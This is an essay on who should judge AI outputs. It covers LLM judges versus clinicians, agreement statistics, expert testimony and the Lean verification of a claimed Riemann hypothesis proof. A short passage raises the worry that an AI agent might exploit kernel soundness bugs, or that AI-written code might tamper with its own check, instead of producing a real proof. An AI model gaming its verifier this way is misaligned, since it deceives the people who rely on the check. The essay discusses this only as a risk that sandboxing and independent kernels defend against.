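# Who should judge AI outputs: choosing evaluators and the authority of expert consensus

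## What it means to judge an AI output, and why a judge is believed

To judge an AI output is to give a verdict on something an AI system has produced, such as that an answer is correct, that a summary leaves out the main point, or that one reply is better than another. Developers use these verdicts to train and compare their systems, and hospitals and regulators rely on them when deciding what to allow. Sometimes a calculation or a test run settles the matter. But there is no such test for much of what people ask of a large language model (a program, such as ChatGPT, that learns from huge amounts of text to write replies). Somebody has to read the reply and judge it, and the verdict can depend on who that is.

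Suppose a man with diabetes asks a chatbot what he should eat, and it recommends a ketogenic (very low-carbohydrate) diet. He likes the answer because it is clear and friendly and includes a week of menus. A dietitian rejects it because it omits the dangers of the diet for someone with his illness. The developer has a second language model grade the answer, and that model approves it as thorough and well organised. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the answer scores 1 if the developer uses the user's or the second model's verdict, 0 if she uses the dietitian's, and 1 if she takes a majority vote of the three.

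The case is invented, but a real dietitian rejected an AI answer on diabetes for much the same reason. This happened in a study reported in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), in which ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in their own field. Ten lay people for each field compared the same pairs, and so did the model GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed more with the lay people than with the specialists. It chose the same answer as the lay people 80% of the time, as the dietitians 64% and as the psychologists 60%, while choosing at random would have matched about half the time. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

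The choice of judge still matters with models newer than GPT-4. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, had three leading models score the same diagnostic answers using the same rubric (a written list of what earns points). The average score was 74% with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, 59% with GPT-5 and 57% with Claude Opus 4.6. Physicians gave the answers an average of 74%, the same as Gemini, but on a different set of cases the physicians averaged 88% and Gemini 77%. The models also don't err in a constant direction. Claude was the harshest of the three on one set and the most lenient on another. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, a jury of AI models tended to score more strictly than clinicians did.

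The score also depends on which human does the judging. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut off the second half of patients' messages and tested whether the AI answers admitted that something was missing. One independent clinician passed 52% of a set of 50 answers and another passed 70%, while four AI judges passed between 66% and 84%. The study is small, with a single author who works at a company, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, someone who hired only the second clinician would have reported a much safer system than someone who hired only the first.

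### Judges, panels and answer keys

A judge, or evaluator, is the person, group or program that people rely on for a verdict on an AI output. An AI judge is a language model in that role. An expert panel is a group of specialists who each give a verdict on the same outputs.

Medicine has used panels for this purpose since long before chatbots, because most conditions have no single test free of error (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*). One example is the study *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*. The researchers had a new test and needed to know which patients really had a bacterial infection. Three physicians reviewed each patient's records and chose a label (bacterial, viral, no infection, or indeterminate) without seeing the others' labels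 or the result of the new test. If at least two chose the same label, that became the diagnosis.

In a majority vote, the verdict is the one that more than half of the judges give. The researchers then used the recorded diagnoses as the reference standard, or answer key, for scoring the test. They could instead have settled disagreements by discussion or by calling in a senior physician, which is adjudication. Reviewer consensus is agreement among people who have each examined a piece of work, as when all the referees of a journal article find it sound. A majority vote can produce a verdict without consensus. If three physicians split two to one, the answer key contains the same entry as if all three had agreed, and later users can't tell which happened unless the researchers kept the individual labels.

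A judge's verdict can also depend on the question asked. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), more than 736 clinicians picked the better of two AI answers and also scored answers on separate criteria, including safety. Their preferences were a poor guide to which answer was safe.

Human judgment is used at several points in AI work. In training, people compare replies and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. In benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), experts write the answer key in advance. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of fraud analysts who label a batch of transactions once, so that they don't have to be called back for each new model. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by visitors' choices between pairs of replies. Specialists also review finished work, as physicians do when they score an AI diagnosis.

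A mistaken verdict in an answer key marks down every later system that gets the question right, while a mistaken verdict used in training changes the system itself. Huyen's example is the question of whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours, with "yes" and "no" as the two possible replies. Voting on which reply people prefer is the wrong way to settle this question, and a model that learns from the votes may learn the wrong thing.

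### Standing and direct checks

A person can have two kinds of reason to accept a judge's verdict. The first is a direct check, a test of the claim that others can repeat and that doesn't depend on who runs it, such as a proof checker, a measurement or a later outcome. For example, if a language model writes a program to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, anyone can run it on 15 and 20 and see whether it returns 5. The second is the judge's standing. The developer in the diabetes case accepts the rejection because a dietitian gave it, and may not know what a ketogenic diet does to blood sugar. The developer's reason is authority-based, meaning that it rests on who asserts the claim and not on the evidence for it.

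In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) defends believing something on authority, a practice with a poor reputation. Suppose A has evidence for a proposition *p*, and B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig argues that B is then rational to believe *p*, even though B's reasons are not evidence for *p* and only show that A knows what she is talking about. He gives two arguments that B's reasons are not evidence for *p*. First, the case for *p* gets no stronger when B finds out about A's evidence. Second, a chain of people who each rely on the next must end with someone who has the evidence, or the belief is unsupported.

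One could object that an expert's word is evidence, since a diet is more likely to be bad if a dietitian condemns it. Hardwig concedes that this depends on what "evidence" means, and makes the weaker claim that the listener's reasons depend on the expert's. That claim seems right, and it is enough here. If a thousand people repeat the dietitian's verdict on her word alone, still only one person has examined the answer.

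Hardwig argues that a lay person who can't carry out an expert's inquiry, weigh its results, or even understand them should usually defer to the expert rather than read up on the subject and make up his own mind. Someone who always insisted on making up his own mind would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred. The lay person can raise objections, but the expert has to decide whether they are any good. How the lay person identifies an expert in the first place is a separate problem, and Hardwig's answer is mostly that he asks other experts. He may refuse to defer if he has reason to think the expert is biased, dishonest or under pressure from colleagues. When the experts are divided, he must either suspend belief or believe on some basis that isn't rational.

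Hardwig applies this rule to experts too. His main example is a physics article with 99 authors. It reports how readily a beam of high-energy light produces certain short-lived particles, a figure calculated from the 37 of 47 recorded events that passed the authors' checks. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Many of the authors could not say how a given number in the article was produced, and because they were all experimentalists, none could have revised the theory in light of the result. Each took the others' word for most of the work. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no single member does. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader. Either way, most of what passes for knowledge rests, for any one person, on authority, and it would be strange to hold verdicts on AI outputs to a higher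 standard.

One can demand that the chain of trust end with the right people. Buckley and colleagues trained a fairly small language model, PrecepTron, to score diagnostic answers the way particular physicians had scored them. On difficult published cases, it agreed with physicians 92% of the time, as often as the physicians agreed with each other. Anyone who trusts PrecepTron is therefore indirectly trusting those physicians, faults included. It gave a high score to one answer that GPT-5 had produced from little more than the opening words of a case, and Buckley and colleagues suspect that this leniency came from the physicians' own grading.

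It's less clear what trust in a general-purpose AI judge ultimately rests on, because no identifiable person examined anything. The usual remedy is to base the AI judge's authority on that of people who did, by showing that it agrees with them. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions in medicine, does this with physicians as the main reference and a separate comparison for every criterion. This caution looks justified, because in one study the paper cites, ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators.

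### When the system is the expert

In Hardwig's account, a lay person defers to an expert because the expert is more likely to be right. Whether a judge of AI outputs deserves the same deference depends on how often the judge is right about the questions at issue, compared with the AI system.

A judge may be more capable than the system, as the dietitian is if she catches errors that the chatbot regularly makes. Her standing is then a good reason to accept her judgment. The judge and the system may also be equally capable. For example, in one of the studies whose findings Buckley and colleagues reproduced, an AI model diagnosed emergency patients about as well as internal medicine physicians did. Hardwig notes that between equals, standing does little to settle a disagreement, and one has to examine the arguments.

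When a model grades its own answers, the judge and the judged are equals, and Hardwig's exception for biased experts may apply. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5's answers passed 86% of the time when GPT-5.5 was the judge and 64% when Gemini 3.5 Flash was. Part of that gap arose because GPT-5.5 graded every model leniently, and the rest was too uncertain to establish that GPT-5.5, taken alone, favours its own answers. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic favouritism of this kind in their three leading models.

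Finally, the judge may be right less often than the system on the questions at issue. Huyen compares this to a student marking the teacher's solution. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the system is right more often, so the judge's standing is no longer a reason to believe the judge. A weaker judge may still judge well, because judging can be easier than producing (many people who can't write a song can recognize a bad one), but Huyen leaves open whether weaker judges are reliable in general.

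Whether the judge or the system is right more often depends on the question. A physician may be worse than a model at naming a rare disease but better at seeing that the patient will never follow the treatment. Finding out which is right more often requires knowing the right answers, which come either from a direct check or from another judge, whose reliability must then be established too.

### Agreement beyond chance

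When no direct check is available, people look at whether the judges agree. But the percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two judges review the same 100 outputs and accept or reject each one.

| | Second judge accepts | Second judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First judge rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 outputs, 70 good and 10 bad, so raw agreement is 80%. But each accepts 80% of everything. If they had handed out their verdicts without reading a word, both would have accepted 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the outputs and both would have rejected 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, the most common agreement coefficient, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

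κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Bland works through the same table with "yes" and "no" exchanged in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, and adds an observer who always gives the more common verdict. The equivalent here is a judge who accepts all 100 outputs. That judge also agrees with the first judge 80% of the time, but their kappa is exactly 0.

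One widely used scale calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Bland regards such labels as only a rough guide, and an estimate from a hundred outputs is also imprecise. His formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.62 in this example, which spans "slight" to "substantial".

Kappa also depends on how many of the outputs are good. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors (one judge's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely), will agree on 82% of outputs whatever the mix of good and bad. On Bland's formula, their kappa is 0.64 if half the outputs are good and 0.39 if nine in ten are, though the judges are equally accurate in both cases. As AI systems improve and most of their outputs become acceptable, kappa will tend to fall for this reason alone. Comparing values from two studies therefore makes little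 sense without knowing the mix in each.

Kappa values from real studies fall on both sides of the worked example's upper limit. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts and an AI judge reached 0.649 when marking exam answers with the reference answer in front of them. Afrasyab's two independent clinicians, who had no reference answer, reached 0.47. His four AI judges reached 0.65 among themselves, though on a larger set of answers and with a version of kappa for larger groups. Kappa measures whether judges give the same verdict, and judges who share a blind spot will do so reliably, so the higher value doesn't show that the AI judges were better. Of the 31 answers in the clinicians' sample that all four AI judges approved, one clinician accepted 84% and the other 74%.

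## Seeing whether the claim can be checked without trusting a judge

Since judges can agree and still be wrong, it makes sense to ask first whether a particular claim needs a judge at all.

The ketogenic diet that the chatbot recommended to the man with diabetes raises questions that need different checks. If the menus are supposed to contain 30 grams of carbohydrate a day, a program can add up the ingredients. If the reply includes a prediction that his blood sugar will fall within three months, a later measurement will show whether it was right, though he would be unwise to test a risky diet this way. Only someone who knows which dangers the reply should mention will notice that one is missing. Whether the menus are appetising is a matter of preference, and the man can judge that better than any dietitian. A developer who asks for one overall verdict mixes these questions together and pays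 a specialist to do some arithmetic that a program could do.

### Waiting for the outcome

Suppose a model gives an 80% chance of rain at an airport tomorrow. By tomorrow evening, anyone can check the rain gauge to see whether it rained, without trusting a meteorologist. But one day can't show whether 80% was the right probability, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see a dry day after about one in five such forecasts, so people usually score many forecasts. The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

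If it rains on a share *p* of such days, a forecaster who always states the probability *q* averages

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Say that it rains on 80% of the days. A model that always says 80% averages 0.16. A bolder model that always says 99% gets the better score on every rainy day, which is four days in five, and still averages 0.196 because the dry days cost it so much. Someone who went by daily impressions would probably have picked the bolder model.

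People still have to decide beforehand which gauge counts and how much water makes a rainy day. This is easy for rain but harder for politics. A forecast of a ceasefire by June can end in a dispute over whether what happened was a ceasefire, which someone then has to judge.

In medicine, the outcome may be hidden. When an AI system marks a mammogram as suspicious, a biopsy can show whether the woman has cancer. A pathologist still has to judge the tissue, but she has better evidence than the image and needn't know what the system concluded. Women with unsuspicious images don't have biopsies, so this check finds false alarms but not missed cancers. Follow-up can find some of those, because some missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening. Doctors call these interval cancers. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by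 two radiologists, and its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Counting the cancers found at screening would have been quicker, but some cancers grow so slowly that they never do any harm, and a system can find more of those without helping anyone. However, a developer may have replaced the system by the time follow-up is complete.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the best case for checking by program, because once every step of a proof is written out, whether each step is valid depends only on fixed rules. Lean is a programming language and "proof assistant" made for this purpose. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it dates from 2013 and reduces the need for repeated checking by hand. Its users have built a shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

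On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he made with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Thousands of published results assume he was right.

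Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code rather than a paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the archive as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. It traces the argument to a method that had already proved an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, and credits Claude with the decisive idea for extending the method to the integers. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

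Anyone judging the claim by its author's standing would have had reason to hesitate. People claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong. This author could not vouch for the whole of his own proof, and his employer had gone public the day before (Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of the timing). According to Hardwig, a lay person may withhold trust from an expert who might be biased, but the author's motives don't matter if the proof can be checked directly.

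The check took about a day. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct, with the endorsement of the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. Their announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published on his blog, Xena, eight days before the proof appeared.

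1. *The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.* Mathlib already contained one, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the year before. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on nor the number 1 (where the function has no ordinary value), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Number theorists can read this and see that it is the classical hypothesis. Because it is older than the proof, nobody could have bent it to fit.

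2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran all of it through Lean without errors and obtained the same output file. Volunteers also searched for "sorry", the word that Lean users put in place of a missing proof, and found none. The main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because an author who adds an axiom of his own can simply assume what he was supposed to prove.

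3. *The code proves that statement and no other.* In 17 million lines, an author could redefine the zeta function somewhere along the way, so that the last line looks right and means something else. The volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the hypothesis and uses only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code and found an exact match.

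4. *The proof is valid.* Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that tests every step against the rules of its logic. The volunteers exported the finished proof as a plain record of definitions and steps, and ran several kernels on it, some of them by other programmers and in other programming languages.

The reason for the export is that Lean files are programs and can run commands while they compile. Buzzard opens AI-written code only in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the computer) because in theory it could delete all his files. It could also tamper with the check meant to test it. The exported record contains nothing to run, so a checker can read it as data.

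The announcement was perhaps slightly early. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But by Maier's account, on the morning of the 22nd the official kernel had accepted every file individually but was still checking the full export, and an official comparison run that Buzzard had said he was waiting for was also unfinished. The communities may have been counting the file-by-file run. Four other kernels had accepted the export by then, and no check had rejected anything. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who keeps a public record of the tests, told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything fishy was "approximately zero", which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

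### Whether the checker can be wrong

A kernel is software, and software has bugs. The serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. Few turned up in Lean for many years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, links to his reports on two rounds of such bugs that August. Some users began to wonder whether an AI agent given a hard proof to produce might look for a soundness bug instead. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless told to. The worry is still reasonable when the proof is too long for anyone to read.

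The main protection against kernel errors is to use several kernels. If two kernels each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a bad proof, and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. Errors are closer to independent when different people write the kernels in different programming languages. But the kernels all implement the same logic, so a flaw in the logic itself would get past all of them.

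Joachim Breitner's kernel, con-leche, is meant to close this gap. It comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless ordinary set theory contains one too. But the compiler, the program that turns con-leche into something a computer can run, could still have bugs. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the language Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both.

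De Moura reports that Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's heavy supervision, so a proof made with Claude passed a checker made with Claude. This is not alarming, because the official kernel checked the consistency proof, and two other kernels from separate projects, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted Alpöge's proof. It also helps that kernels work differently from language models. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the fuzzy, statistical workings of AI models with the "hyper-literal" workings of a proof checker. An AI judge estimates whether an argument is good, whereas a kernel applies the same rules to each step and stops at the first violation.

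Size is a more practical limit. A direct check is one that others can repeat, but fewer people can do so as proofs grow. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He would not comment on the proof until he could see it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. One existing project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura concedes that the current way of using outside kernels does not scale that far.

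Most people who believe that Alpöge's proof is correct have therefore not checked it, and rely on the authority of those who did. That is still a better reason for belief than a thousand people repeating one expert's verdict, because each of the dozens who compiled the code ran all of it. A sceptic who doubts them needs a large computer and some skill with Lean to check the proof, but not expertise in number theory.

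### Referees, senior mathematicians and the Clay Institute

For most of the history of mathematics, a proof has counted as correct once a few competent people have read it and found nothing wrong. This kind of review could not settle the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were nearly certain the proof was correct but could not certify it. Hales then led a successful project to write the proof in a form that a proof assistant could check.

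Buzzard has long complained that some results rest on less than this and count as established mainly because senior mathematicians in the field accept them. An outsider who wants to know whether a gap in the literature is serious has to ask one of them. The senior mathematicians usually know, and Hardwig would tell the outsider to defer to them.

Relying on authorities works badly when they conflict, as they did over an earlier claim about the Riemann hypothesis. In the Lean forum thread *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, Fabricius (2021) wrote that an Indian expert committee had found Eswaran's proof correct after a year-long open review. Fifteen minutes later, Patrick Massot replied that the error had been well known for years. Because there was no proof file to run, a reader who couldn't follow the mathematics had only the reported word of a committee against the word of a forum member.

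The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, relies on the older practice. Its rules, as summarised in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance among mathematicians. On 22 November, a day after the Lean community certified the proof, the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. The two-year wait had not begun by December, because no journal had yet published a complete account that people could read.

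Martin Bridson, the institute's president, called the news "an announcement of historic significance", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But he told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

The two-year wait adds little to the machine check as a test of correctness. It gives readers time to find mistakes, but readers who could not certify the Kepler proof would have no chance with 17 million lines of uncommented code. General acceptance is a separate requirement. Mathematicians tend to accept a proof when they can follow it and use its ideas, and a prize committee can reasonably insist on that. The institute's website lists the problem as "unsolved" because a procedure is incomplete, which is not evidence against the proof.

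### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A kernel can establish that a proof proves a certain formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they had in mind. Xena illustrates this with two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean statement is about natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. It is false because setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 0 gives 0 + 0 = 0.

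That mistake would do little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement and every attempt would fail to compile. A mistake that makes the statement easier is worse, because then the proof compiles. This happened with problem 124 on the list of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had posed it in several papers but left an important condition out of some of them. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved the version without the condition in Lean within hours. The proof was valid, and the formal statement matched something Erdős had written. But it took people who knew the literature to see that this version follows from a known result, and that the harder problem Erdős had presumably meant was still open.

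How much reading this takes varies widely. Stating the Riemann hypothesis in Lean takes a few lines on top of definitions that experts had already vetted. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs over 10,000 further lines because Mathlib lacks many of the concepts. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

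He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would most likely have made the theorem false, and then no proof would have compiled. This is a good argument against mistakes like the zeros in Fermat's theorem. It gives less protection against mistakes like the one in problem 124, where the error made the theorem easier. To catch those, someone who knows both Lean and group theory has to read the definitions.

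### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids and is also on the Clay Institute's list. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had put its results fully into Lean. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he and Alpöge had made on related equations. He made public three results whose proofs had been verified in Lean, and held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. Mathematicians used to announce results once they or a few colleagues were convinced.

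The following month OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once. How far to trust one of them depends on what accompanies it. According to Buzzard, around 45% came with some Lean code (elsewhere in the same post he counts 290, which would be 40%). For the rest, readers have only the text and OpenAI's reputation, so somebody has to referee them. OpenAI has since retracted three of the manuscripts without code because of a sign error. That is under 1% of them, but it only counts errors someone has noticed, and nobody knows how many of the papers anyone has read closely.

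A manuscript that comes with Lean code hasn't necessarily had its main theorem formally checked. In about 38 of the 290 cases, the code doesn't even contain that theorem. Manuscript 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. The headline theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript, so the corollary has a formal proof, but the claimed proof of the conjecture is only in the text. Buzzard finds the formal proof of the corollary impressive in itself, and stresses that OpenAI never claimed more for the code. But a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could wrongly conclude that a machine had confirmed the conjecture.

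The other 250 or so manuscripts have code that at least states the main result. When Buzzard wrote, many had not yet been systematically checked against the four criteria that the Lean community later applied to Alpöge's proof, though he had no reason to think that any would fail. Most are probably fine, but that conclusion relies on a judgment about OpenAI and its methods until outsiders check the manuscripts against the criteria, which takes some computing time and an expert to read the statement.

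It is tempting to skip reading the definitions. After the release, some enthusiasts called for all mathematics to be formalised as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to the aim but warn that a badly run effort would probably do "lasting damage". For example, a wrong definition could enter a shared library, and every later theorem that used it would pass the kernel while meaning something slightly different from what its readers believe.

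### Whether anyone understands it, and whether it matters

Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain his proof from beginning to end. Mint (2026) quotes him as saying that he presented it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He expects the argument to become much simpler, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft that explains some of its methods. Mint and other outlets report that a written-out version runs to over 250,000 pages, but that figure may be unreliable, since Alpöge has reportedly apologised for a joke about it.

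Some mathematicians regard the lack of understanding as a defect. James Maynard, who holds a Fields Medal, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Eugenia Cheng denies that the proof is mathematics at all. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes her comparing it to flying to the top of Everest in a helicopter, which is a feat of engineering and has nothing to do with mountaineering.

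The comparison is apt if the purpose of a proof is to give people insight. It doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, since the helicopter does reach the summit. Mathematicians whose results assume the Riemann hypothesis can now drop that assumption, but those who hoped a proof would explain why the zeros lie on a line will have to wait for an explanation from the people now reading the code.

A kernel also can't check whether a result is new or important. It would accept a proof just as readily if someone had published the same theorem fifty years ago. Before Alpöge's proof, Anthropic had published a smaller result on the zeta function, which Claude found while failing to prove the hypothesis. The Lean version passed a check by one of the standard comparison tools, but Claude had still recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Two of the company's mathematicians, one of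 them Alpöge, examined how the findings related to earlier work.

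## Choosing who judges: specialists, lay people, users or AI models

If no program or measurement can settle a claim, someone has to choose a judge, and the person choosing often knows less about the subject than the candidates do. Suppose the developer of the diabetes chatbot hires two dietitians, and one rejects a reply as dangerous while the other calls it fine. She can't decide between them by studying the reply, because she hired them for knowledge she lacks. She could ask a third dietitian, but she would need a reason to trust that one too.

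### How a lay person can recognise an expert

Lay people who have to judge experts face what Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/expert problem. Hardwig had described lay people's trust in experts as blind, but Goldman thinks it needn't be. He counts people as experts if they have a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Lay people can't observe these qualities directly, but Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence for them: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

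The developer can start by asking each dietitian to argue her case. Some of their claims will be "esoteric", Goldman's word for statements that only specialists can assess, such as that a ketogenic diet is dangerous in combination with certain diabetes drugs. But if a dietitian adds that the reply contains no question about which drugs the man takes, the developer can check this in the reply. If one dietitian also rebuts every point the other makes and gets no rebuttals back, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can give those without knowing much. The same caution applies to an AI judge's explanations of its scores, because a language model can be fluent whether or not it is right.

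Counting how many other dietitians take each side is less helpful than it looks, because agreement adds little if they all got their opinion from the same place. (Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general.)

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university that awards a degree vouches that the graduate has mastered the methods and facts the field considers fundamental, so the degree is worth only as much as the field. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the real expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials. A credential may also certify a different skill from the one the developer needs. The dietitians whom Szymanski and colleagues recruited had practised for an average of 9.6 years and the psychologists for 15.2, but only three of the ten dietitians and none of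 the psychologists had used AI tools in their work or research. They may have been excellent judges of advice with little practice at spotting the mistakes chatbots typically make.

Interests are often easier to find out about. If one of the two dietitians sells ketogenic meal plans and nothing else separates them, the developer should trust the other.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. He argues that lay people can check some of an expert's past answers even if they can't judge her present ones, because a claim that only specialists can assess at one time may be checkable by anyone later. In 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a car runs again after a mechanic has worked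 on it. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when the expert had to pick the right answer out of thousands, as a doctor does with medicines. Once a lay person has verified a few experts this way, she has some reason to trust the people they trained or recommend, which gives credentials back some of their value.

Choosing evaluators is harder when the work they judge is new. No outside expert has assessed a reply that a chatbot wrote this morning, and there is no outcome yet to check it against. The developer can still listen to evaluators' arguments and ask about their interests, but she can find out whether others agree only by paying more people to read the reply. Credentials and track records come from earlier questions, so they are relevant only to the extent that the new outputs resemble the old ones. A dietitian who is very good at finding errors in her students' essays might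 miss an invented reference in a polished AI answer, because her students rarely invent references.

Goldman admits that people can rarely get experts' track records. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. But the developer is better placed than a juror, because she can test her judges before she hires them.

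### Scoring judges on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke developed a way of doing this for risk analysis, where people often need estimates of quantities that nobody has measured. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain the method, which they call the classical model, in *Expert Elicitation*. Analysts ask the experts two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the analysts want answered. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the answers (or will soon), but the experts don't.

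For every question, each expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. She therefore expects the true value to fall between her lowest and highest numbers nine times in ten.

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten calibration questions and the truth falls outside three of them. She should have expected one miss. If she is well calibrated and the questions are independent, the chance of no misses is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The chance of exactly one is 0.387 and of exactly two is 0.194. These add up to 0.93, which leaves a 7% chance of three or more misses through bad luck. The chance of four or more is about 1%, and of five or more about 0.2%.

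Cooke uses a probability of this kind as the expert's score for statistical accuracy. An expert could do well on it by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds a second score for how informative the answers are. For example, if experts are estimating the share of a population exposed to a hazard, a range from 5% to 10% is far more informative than one from 3% to 90%. Cooke multiplies the two scores to get the expert's combined score.

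In practice, boldness hardly makes up for being wrong, even though the two scores are multiplied, because information scores within a study usually differ by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by factors of hundreds or thousands. Say that a cautious expert scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, while a bold one scores 0.002 and 3. Their combined scores are 0.5 and 0.006. Cooke also gives no weight in the final estimate to experts whose accuracy scores fall below a cutoff.

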